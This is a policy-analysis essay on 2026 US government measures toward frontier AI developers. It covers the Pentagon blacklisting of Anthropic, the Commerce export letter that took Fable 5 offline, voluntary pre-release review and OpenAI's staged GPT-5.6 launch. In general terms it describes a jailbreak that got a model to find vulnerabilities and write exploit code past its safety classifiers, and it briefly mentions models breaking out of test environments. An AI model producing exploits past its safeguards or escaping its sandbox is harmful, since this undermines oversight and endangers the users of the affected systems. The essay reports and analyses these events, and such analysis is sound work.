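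Contract clauses could require AI suppliers to report incidents. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth directed that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" term, and a similar instruction could require suppliers to report a dangerous capability within a set number of days. FAR 52.204-29 and 52.204-30 already provide for a related duty, under which contractors may have to identify where they use an excluded product, report it and stop using it. The contract terms proposed in 2026 mostly served a purpose other than reporting. The General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies, proposed government-wide AI terms that would give agencies a licence for any lawful use. Like Hegseth's instruction, this would remove limits that a developer may consider necessary for safety. A Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers, which The Vanguard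 USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* mentions, comes closer to a safety condition.

Stop-work orders are the quickest tool once a contract is running. Days after Trump's order, the National Nuclear Security Administration sent them to Anthropic and told its own teams to pause projects that used Claude. An agency could do the same after a serious incident, while it waits for an explanation. A stop-work order gives the supplier a reason to provide information, though it doesn't produce any by itself.

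Suspension and debarment exclude a company from federal contracts more generally. The usual procedures give the company notice and a chance to respond, so they are slower than the route Hegseth took but easier to defend in court. Once a company is excluded, contractors need a compelling reason to give it a subcontract above $45,000, unless the subcontract is for off-the-shelf products.

The designation power fits safety reports about threats to Pentagon systems better than reports about other dangers. A jailbreak that lets an outsider make a Pentagon system leak data would probably qualify, because Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to disrupt or spy on it. A finding that the same model helps amateurs make a pathogen would fit badly, because it shows no obvious threat to the working of Pentagon systems. In both cases, the model would stay on sale to everyone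 else.

The designation also rested on a technical error. The memo behind it was based on access that Anthropic did not have, even though people in the Pentagon had tested Claude and knew how it was installed. Anthropic would probably have pointed out the error if it had been allowed to respond first. The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes it easier for an agency to act without hearing from the company when the agency claims urgency, and alarming safety reports are most likely to arrive in those circumstances.

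This case may also make suppliers hesitate to put in writing frank assessments of what their models cannot safely do, like the one of Claude in Amodei's emails. In a brief to Lin, 38 people who work on AI warned that the government's actions would chill professional debate about the technology's risks.

### How much a federal contract weighs

The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years. Anthropic told Lin that the full ban would cost it "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026. Even $2 billion would be twenty times the agreement's average yearly value, so most of the pressure came from the effect on other customers. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a rival model in work for the Food and Drug Administration.

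Those losses depended heavily on how far the ban reached. The estimate of several billion dollars assumed that Anthropic would lose all business with federal agencies and defense contractors. Lin's injunction removed most of that threat after a month and left the narrower Pentagon exclusion in place. Amodei had said that this exclusion did not affect the "vast majority" of customers, according to the April order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic kept its two restrictions and continued to grow, and by September the D.C. Circuit could cite reports that its valuation had passed $900 billion since the exclusion. Valuation is a poor measure of lost sales, however, and Anthropic still maintains that the blacklisting has cost it billions, as CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's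 security risk branding* reports.

A contract clause requiring incident reports would put only the contract at stake. That is a modest sum for a company of Anthropic's size, so the clause would mainly influence developers that want federal business and find reporting easy. The Pentagon's bargaining power also depends on having other suppliers. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised its concerns, and OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the ban. If every leading developer refused to share its safety tests, the Pentagon would have to drop the requirement or go without the best models.

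## Export control: the order that took Fable 5 offline

The Pentagon's designation left Claude on sale to everyone outside military work. In June 2026 the Commerce Department went further, using a private letter about exports to make two Anthropic models unavailable to all customers worldwide for 19 days. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes this as the first time the US government explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. The dispute began with a report of a jailbreak.

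### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like harmful hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and repairing software flaws.

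Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total attacking those safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None found a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. A person close to the company said Anthropic had told the government about the launch date several times and heard no objection, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

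Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a narrower jailbreak. Its researchers prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models. Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

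Accounts of Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and said only that the threat was to national security. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before making either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own employees. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

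Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone. Lutnick appears to have wanted the shutdown. A US official said in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick that night and said the models would have to go offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

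### How Anthropic got the models back

Senior technical staff from Anthropic went to Washington that weekend and negotiated with Commerce, the NSA, the Treasury and two White House offices. The official who spoke to Axios said that Anthropic wanted to show it had already solved the problem, but CAISI and the NSA judged its first changes inadequate and asked for more.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to organizations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. He kept the restrictions on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quotes his finding that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for these trusted partners. The model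 with fewer safeguards came back first, which makes sense for an export control because Commerce could name the users of Mythos 5 but not the members of the public who used Fable 5.

Lutnick withdrew the rest of the order on 30 June, citing a new evaluation of the "diversion risks", meaning the chance that the models would reach the wrong hands, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* records. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. DW, drawing on Reuters, reported that Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively and address them. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, lists three more conditions:

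- Anthropic would coordinate with the government on future models
- it would report malicious activity
- Mythos 5 would stay with approved US organizations

Anthropic published a longer set of commitments. It promised to give designated agencies early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. Its staff would work alongside the government's testers, and it would set aside computing power for government research. Anthropic also promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to let them test each repair. The government had learned of the Amazon jailbreak second-hand, through a chief executive's call about another subject.

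The exact terms, however, remain undisclosed. *Ceasefire Not Peace Treaty*, by the law firm Spencer Fane, points out that Lutnick's letter contains no criteria for reimposing the controls and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. In September Lutnick said the administration now trusted Anthropic because "they've done what we asked" (Axios, *Lutnick*, 2026). Another developer could not work out from that what it would have to do to avoid the same treatment.

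### The two legal grounds

Is-informed letters usually cover particular shipments. Commerce has sent them fairly regularly to American exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment, requiring licences for sales to named Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The June letter instead named two products, and its restrictions applied to nearly all non-Americans. Lutnick cited two legal grounds for the letter, which the law firm Mayer Brown examines in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

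Section 4817 of the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, works in two steps. First, several agencies together identify emerging technologies that are essential to national security. They must consider what other countries are developing and whether a control would slow the technology's spread, and they must give public notice and take comments. Second, the Commerce Department controls exports of those technologies. It may use interim controls, such as telling a company that it needs a licence.

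The power to send letters under section 4817 therefore seems to depend on the first step. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two members of Congress from each party asked Lutnick whether his department had followed the required process before restricting the models. A month later Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, testified that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required. Unless agencies had already identified a category of technology that includes these models, his testimony undermines the use of section 4817. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power, so a court would have no earlier practice to guide it.

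Congress also barred Commerce from using Section 4817, which Lutnick cited, to control anything that emergency sanctions law exempts, including "informational materials". The Harvard Law Review essay describes that exemption as a limit on sanctions that the export regulations lack, which is true of the regulations in general but not of controls under Section 4817.

The other ground was 15 C.F.R. 744.22, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. It lets BIS require a licence for specific exports that pose an unacceptable risk of going to military intelligence in China, Russia, Venezuela or a few other countries. The organizations it names include Russia's GRU and the intelligence bureau of China's Joint Staff Department. BIS doesn't have to consult other agencies first, so Kessler's answer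 fits this rule much better. Under the rule, BIS also reviews licence applications with a presumption of denial, so Anthropic had little chance of getting a licence.

Lutnick wrote that the models might reach military intelligence users in countries of concern. Mayer Brown accept that the models' reported hacking abilities give this finding some factual basis, but say that using it to require a licence for every foreign person is unprecedented. The requirement covers people with no apparent link to military intelligence, such as a Canadian programmer. The government could reply that a Russian military intelligence officer can pose as a Canadian programmer, and that Anthropic could not tell them apart. But according to the Harvard Law Review essay, the letter did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible.

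### Is using a model an export?

Both grounds apply only to exports (including deemed exports) and other transfers. When a customer in Toronto types a prompt, Anthropic's servers generate a reply and send back the text, while the model itself stays on the servers.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the government could have been trying to control the model's weights, its outputs or access to the running model. Each of these targets raises a different legal problem.

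| Object of control | Why it might be covered | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The weights are the technology itself | They never leave the company's servers, so the control reaches foreign employees but not ordinary users |
| Dangerous outputs | The rules cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, possibly including instructions for a cyberattack | Most outputs are harmless |
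| Any access to the model | If the safeguards fail, only a complete ban keeps dangerous outputs from foreigners | BIS has not traditionally treated remote use of software as an export |

Writing on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, Rozenshtein called the legal framework "at least" facially plausible, whereas he considered the Pentagon's designation legally dubious. He did not say that the order was lawful, and he thought it "far from clear" that remote use was an export. The Harvard Law Review essay, which appeared after the letter was public, is more sceptical. It disagrees with Rozenshtein mainly over outputs. Lutnick had restricted the two models without mentioning particular outputs or the controlled items that they might help someone build.

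The Harvard Law Review essay also draws on BIS's earlier rules. In 2016 BIS explained that potential access to a technology does not release it, because access alone reveals nothing about how the technology works. The deemed-export rule also leaves out object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. This exclusion weakens a possible government argument that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on a large number of its answers. Distillation is slow and uncertain, so it is hardly a stronger case for a release than object code.

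BIS's own advice supports the sceptics. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, it said remote access to software in the cloud is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that the opinions are still on the bureau's website and that companies still rely on them. The remote-access bill that the House passed in January 2026 also implies that BIS lacked the power to control such access.

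The theory about outputs has more support than the essay suggests. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, written before the order, describes tests by the Law Reform Institute on models from four leading US developers. In response to plain questions, without jailbreaks, every model produced information that probably counts as controlled technical data for at least one category of weapons or military equipment. The tests concerned the State Department's arms-export rules, but Commerce defines technology similarly. An answer written for one user is not published information, and the developer may be liable even if the user tricked the model.

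A legal order based on this theory would have to identify the forbidden outputs, and Lutnick's did not. Developers would also struggle to obey such an order, because an expert can need hours to decide whether a single answer is controlled, and the decision depends on who receives the answer.

The order probably had its strongest legal basis when applied to Anthropic's foreign employees who worked directly with the weights. Rozenshtein points out that these employees were also among the people best placed to repair the safeguards. BIS's past positions greatly weaken the government's case for applying the order to ordinary users. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Fortune that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", and he also saw a possible First Amendment problem.

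### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but its customer Legion LegalTech did. The California company, which makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, sued on 23 June in the federal court in Washington. Its software developers in Canada had lost access at once, and it called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*. Legion asked the court to set the order aside and said it would also seek a preliminary order blocking enforcement. It claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the government had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

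*Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reports that Legion dropped the case within days of the order's withdrawal. No court decided whether remote use of a model is an export, so BIS can argue again that it is.

A ruling would have been hard to get in any case. Section 4821 of the export control law exempts most of what Commerce does under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, including the parts on rulemaking and judicial review. A challenger therefore cannot make the usual claim that an agency acted arbitrarily or ignored the evidence. A challenger can still argue, as Legion did, that the government violated the Constitution or acted entirely outside its statute, but courts rarely accept the second argument.

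The exemption also appeared in an earlier export law, where it made licensing decisions "final and unreviewable", according to the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure. In 1991 ACUS concluded that the exemption was unnecessary for national security and recommended repealing it. Congress nevertheless included it in the 2018 act.

### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

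David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. The administration was concerned partly because of the capabilities that the safeguards restricted. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable 5 is the same underlying model. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not a national security threat because they did not surpass the level set by Mythos. On that view, a gap in Fable's safeguards could expose much more capability than the same gap in a weaker model.

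Anthropic responded by testing whether other models could produce what the Amazon researchers had obtained. It found that many weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit, including its small model Haiku 4.5, could reproduce Fable's demonstration. Anthropic said the technique gave access to routine defensive work that Fable's classifiers blocked only because the company had set them to be unusually cautious.

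Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions that people defending a system would ask, and that the government's reaction seemed "way out of line" with the report. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position within two days of the shutdown.

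These tests show that the Amazon demonstration added little to what attackers could already do, but they don't establish the most a skilled attacker could have done with Fable 5 using the same technique. Finding that out would require trying the technique on much harder tasks, such as linking several flaws into a working attack, and comparing Fable's results with those of weaker models. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. The government has published no evidence to the contrary, so Anthropic's public argument is the stronger one, though much of it depends on the company's own testing.

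Anthropic nevertheless closed the gap by training a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The 99% figure covers only one known technique, so it is weak evidence of how well Fable 5 would withstand new ones. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials at first insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model. The government eventually accepted weaker safeguards.

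The two sides had no shared measure of how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work is needed to turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would score very low on the first criterion. It might score higher on the third, because by Anthropic's description the technique was mostly asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws.

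### What CAISI thought

Kessler told a House committee in July that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call". Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said this work belonged elsewhere in the Commerce Department and named CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). He also said is-informed letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

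His account is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". CAISI was supposed to supply the technical case for the shutdown, but if Anthropic is right, it thought highly of the safeguards that had prompted the shutdown.

Both accounts could be true. Safeguards may be extremely strong overall and still have one gap that needs repair, which would also explain why CAISI reportedly rejected Anthropic's first changes. CAISI may also have reached its favourable view after the order, since the letter went out about a day after Jassy's call to Bessent and left little time for a thorough evaluation. The US official who described the government's tests to Axios did not make clear whether they came before or after the letter. CAISI's view is known only through Anthropic and an unnamed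 official, so outsiders cannot tell what it advised on 12 June.

The government may also have had reasons largely unrelated to the jailbreak. In the weeks before the launch, officials approved a list of 111 organizations that would get an earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. The NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to Washington Post reporting that Herrera and Nolan cite. A suspected leak to China fits the military-intelligence rule better than a jailbreak does, but it would have been a reason to restrict Mythos 5 and only a weak reason to take Fable 5 away from the public.

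### Fast, blunt and hard to contest

Anthropic took both models offline less than five hours after receiving the letter, and about a day after Jassy spoke to Bessent. No other US agency could have stopped an unwilling developer so quickly. But the government had tested Fable 5 before the launch, and it sent the letter only after the model had been public for three days. If the danger was as grave as Sacks said, that delay mattered, because anyone who knew the technique had already had time to use it.

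The letter also led Anthropic to build a new classifier and give the government earlier access and more information. Anthropic says it was already committed to working with the government. It might have repaired the classifier without an order, but the shutdown gave it a strong reason to hurry.

The order was imprecise. Lutnick wanted to keep the models from a small number of intelligence services, but the order cut off a model that Anthropic said was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Many of them were Americans, and some were using the models to repair the kind of flaws that worried the government. The 26 June letter was much more precise because it named approved users, but it required two weeks of negotiation and worked only for a model with a short list of customers.

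Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could take a more precise approach by describing the worrying capabilities in technical terms and publishing them under 0Y521, a temporary category of the control list. Every developer would then know where the limit was. The existing category for model weights, ECCN 4E091, did not cover remote use.

The hardest part of the order to defend was how difficult it was to review. Anthropic received no written evidence before it had to comply, and the letter did not describe the security concern in any detail. Nobody outside the government could check the technical assessment, and the order could not be challenged in court in the usual way. At Kessler's hearing, Representative Gregory Meeks complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to individual companies. Kessler replied to another member that he did not think more regulation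 "equates to more national security".

Secrecy could also discourage people from sharing safety information. The Atlantic Council warns that developers may tell CAISI less if anything they tell it can lead to a shutdown. It proposes that BIS restrict a model only after a written finding from CAISI, and that the conditions for a review not depend on what companies volunteer. A security team that finds a minor flaw in a partner's model may also hesitate to report it if the government might respond by withdrawing the product.

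### Open-weight models and American users

The order worked because Anthropic ran both models on servers it controlled. Once a developer has published a model's weights, users can keep running their copies whatever the developer does. BIS would have to act before the release, and would then face the same free-speech objections as in the encryption cases. It has even less power over foreign developers. The letter to Anthropic did not affect Kimi K2.7, which could reproduce the same demonstration.

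The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that Anthropic might have used the exception for published software. That argument is awkward for the company because it had given the public access to Fable 5 but never given anyone the program. If that access is too little to count as a release, it may also be too little to count as publication.

Export controls have even less legal reach over Americans, who fall outside the deemed-export rules. They lost Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not separate them from everyone else. After the order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers to evaluate whether they need controls based on users' nationality. A developer with reliable nationality checks could respond to the next letter by blocking only foreigners.

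This would fit export controls more precisely to their legal purpose but make them less useful for safety. An American criminal could keep using the jailbreak, and a foreign intelligence officer could try to borrow or buy an American's account. The checks would also burden companies such as Legion, whose staff work in more than one country. BIS could still protect against some foreign users, but it could no longer count on an export letter to take a dangerous model off the American market.

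## Voluntary review: Executive Order 14409 and the staged release of GPT-5.6

Ten days before the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invited developers to let the government examine their models. Two weeks after the restriction, OpenAI postponed the public launch of its GPT-5.6 models because officials asked it to. OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, but people still disagree about whether it could have refused.

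### What CAISI gets from its agreements

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, had agreements with developers before the order. It announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute. MeriTalk reported that CAISI later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by the time Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, including some on advanced models that were still unreleased.

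Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with weaker safeguards or none, so its testers can measure what the model itself can do. A test of the public version would partly measure its filters. The agreements also cover testing after release and in classified settings, and evaluators from other agencies may take part. The developer decides how to respond to a bad result, and NIST refers only to "voluntary product improvements".

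CAISI's $10 million annual appropriation has not grown in three years. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, including part of a $10 million government technology loan spread over two years. The loan explains why some accounts say Britain's AI Security Institute has eight times CAISI's budget and others say almost six times. The British institute also has more than three times CAISI's staff. The think tank IFP estimates that even a minimal version of CAISI, running basic evaluations and setting baseline standards, would need $26 million a year. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee that recruiting is hard because the experts CAISI needs can earn more at private companies.

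Transformer describes CAISI's staff as among the best technical talent in Washington but says nobody has to listen to them. CAISI seems to have tested Fable 5 days before the shutdown, with little effect on the decision. The safety documents OpenAI and Anthropic published for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. This difference is weak evidence about the quality of CAISI's work, since developers choose what to put in those documents and CAISI may have reported its findings privately.

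Politics has also disrupted CAISI. In April the White House removed the unit's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months. In June the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Kratsios and the national cyber director about those reports (Senator Budd's office, *CAISI Letter*, 2026).

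### What section 3 of the order provides

Executive Order 14409 put other agencies in charge of reviewing frontier models. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to design the process. They only had to consult the Commerce Department, through CAISI's parent body. The NSA's director decides which models are covered, using the classified benchmark.

The text in the Federal Register lets a developer do three things under the voluntary framework:

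- ask the government whether a model under development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose the partners that get the model early

The order sets no limit on the time between the trusted partners getting the model and its public launch, though news reports often say that the 30 days run up to the public launch.

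The government cannot cite the order to block a launch, because section 3 disclaims any licensing power. A developer also could not use the order to hold officials to the 30 days, because its final section states that it creates no enforceable rights against the government.

The Congressional Research Service says the process could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. Developers that do take part may face more probing questions about a model's architecture, training data and red-teaming results. Collecting those details on federal systems would also create an attractive target for spies and criminals.

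Some secrecy about the benchmark is reasonable, because a published test of hacking ability could help attackers and would let developers train their models to pass it. But De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that the government published the key lengths that triggered export controls on encryption while keeping its assessment methods classified. She proposes a similar public screen for AI, based on computing power or capability, so that a developer can predict before training ends whether the government will want to review its model.

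### How OpenAI staged GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before it announced the models on 26 June, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, held meetings at the White House in early June. The company had planned an open launch, but Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that it released the models to about 20 companies instead.

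The request followed concerns at the White House offices of the national cyber director and the science adviser. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reports that the administration wanted to give intelligence agencies time to find threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the models. There was some reason for concern, since OpenAI said that Sol, the most powerful of the three models, matched Anthropic's Mythos on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, while producing about a third as much text. OpenAI also said that Sol stayed below the "critical" level of cyber risk in the company's safety framework, and that the company had used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on automated attempts to break the safeguards.

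Accounts differ on who chose the 20 companies. OpenAI wrote only that it had "shared" their participation with the government. Axios reported that the government had approved them, and Altman reportedly told his staff that officials would approve customers case by case. Altman's reported message is probably more accurate, since OpenAI had reasons to make the process sound less like a permit system in its public statement. Nobody published the criteria for approval.

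Altman called the limited launch "bad news" in a public post and said OpenAI was working to make the models generally available as fast as it could. The company also said this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, according to Geo News' *OpenAI to launch new model after US freeze* (2026).

CAISI then ran further tests, and OpenAI sent specialists to Washington to answer technical questions. Commerce officials cleared the wider launch, according to a Reuters report cited in Outlook Business' *US Gives Green Light to OpenAI's GPT-5.6*. On 7 July OpenAI announced that it would release the models to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. CAISI had stopped publishing its findings by then, so outsiders cannot tell whether the extra tests found a problem or whether OpenAI changed anything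 as a result.

As a safety measure, the staged release had clear advantages over the order against Fable 5. Officials acted before the public had the models, and nobody lost a tool they were already using. But it worked only because OpenAI agreed. It also followed no written procedure, because the framework that Executive Order 14409 called for did not yet exist.

### The secret framework

The administration finished the framework on time, around 1 August, and planned to discuss it with companies the following Tuesday, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before that meeting. The Croatian outlet tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, citing American reporting, says that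 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. These three may have seen the draft but not the final version.

Classification only partly explains the secrecy. A White House official said the government would not necessarily publish unclassified material. Officials planned to share the criteria for covered models only with developers and researchers who needed them. Semafor expected the framework to resemble the reviews already under way, and noted that a company left out of the briefing would have trouble deciding whether to join. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that developers of open models were mostly in that position, and that groups on the left and right wanted the document published.

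CBS News reported in September that neither the companies nor the government had to release the results of a review or even disclose that one had taken place. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that by mid-October, outsiders still did not know which models the review process covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments. Such a limit would matter because Britain's institute tests many of the same models and has more staff to do it.

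De Mooy's proposals would answer most of these questions without revealing the benchmark. She wants a maximum review period, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power. She also wants written reasons, an appeal to another authority, and yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, for how long, and with what outcome.

The secrecy also makes it hard to tell what part the government played in OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported on 28 September that the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's own standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Earlier that month, Altman had said that OpenAI had submitted a model called Astra for government review and that the process was "productive",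 but he did not say which version. If officials reviewed GPT-6.1, their findings may have influenced the decision, but OpenAI cited only its own standards. The framework's benchmark measures cyber capabilities, so a model could pass it and still fail alignment tests.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

After several developers disclosed that models had broken out of their test environments, the White House turned to a broader voluntary commitment. On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the short Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. ANI's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes its four layers of control at length. Each company will monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, and an internal team will check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor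 will make its own assessment, and an independent board committee will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

All of those reports go to the company's own board. None of the four layers requires a company to tell an agency about a dangerous finding, so the accord does little to get safety information to the government. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) noted in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance. The accord states that it may eventually make sense to write these steps into law. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed it as a step toward self-regulation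 but noted that many questions remained open.

Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but declined to sign the accord, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. Trump announced the force five days later. It has no statutory authority or budget, and it answers to the president and his chief of staff. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it with three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson of the FTC, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director. The force cannot order a developer to do anything, but its leaders can use the powers of their own agencies. Ferguson, for example, was already investigating two of the companies that had signed.

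The force adopted its charter on 15 October, so its 120 days run out in mid-February 2027. It asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks and discussed no new laws or rules. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the force's leaders warned companies that week that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of problems. Michael is to build a system for developers to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. According to MeriTalk, Kupor told CNBC that the force was also considering how to verify companies' claims independently, perhaps through outside auditors whose work officials could check.

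In an interview for The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*, Michael agreed that export controls were an appropriate way to keep companies in line and gave Fable 5 as the example. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports his account that Anthropic refused to pull back a jailbroken model and was under export controls within two hours. Michael added that the executive branch had many other tools to enforce cooperation, including enforcement by the Justice Department.

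Neither legal ground Commerce used in June mentions cooperation, so a letter sent to punish a company for staying out of a voluntary programme would have to give some other reason. Michael's interview could help the company argue that this reason was a pretext. But courts can review such letters only on narrow grounds, so the threat may work even if its legal basis is weak.

### Is voluntary review a licence in practice?

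The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government now controls when developers may release frontier models, what standards the models must meet and who gets them first. It concedes that no single step created a licensing regime but says the steps together amount to one. Adam Conner, who wrote the piece, also wrote the October article on the framework's open questions. Some lawyers read the situation similarly. Mondaq's *License To Model* puts "voluntary" in quotation marks and describes the framework as backed by the threat of immediate export controls.

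The GPT-5.6 release had some features of a licence and lacked others.

| Feature of a licence | The GPT-5.6 release |
|---|---|
| Release without approval is illegal | No known law or order forbade an open launch |
| Officials approve the release | Commerce officials reportedly cleared it in July |
| Applicants know the criteria | Officials published none |
| The decision has a deadline | None was public, and the limited preview lasted 13 days |
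| Going ahead anyway brings a penalty | None was announced, but Commerce had just taken Fable 5 offline |
| The applicant can appeal | No procedure existed |

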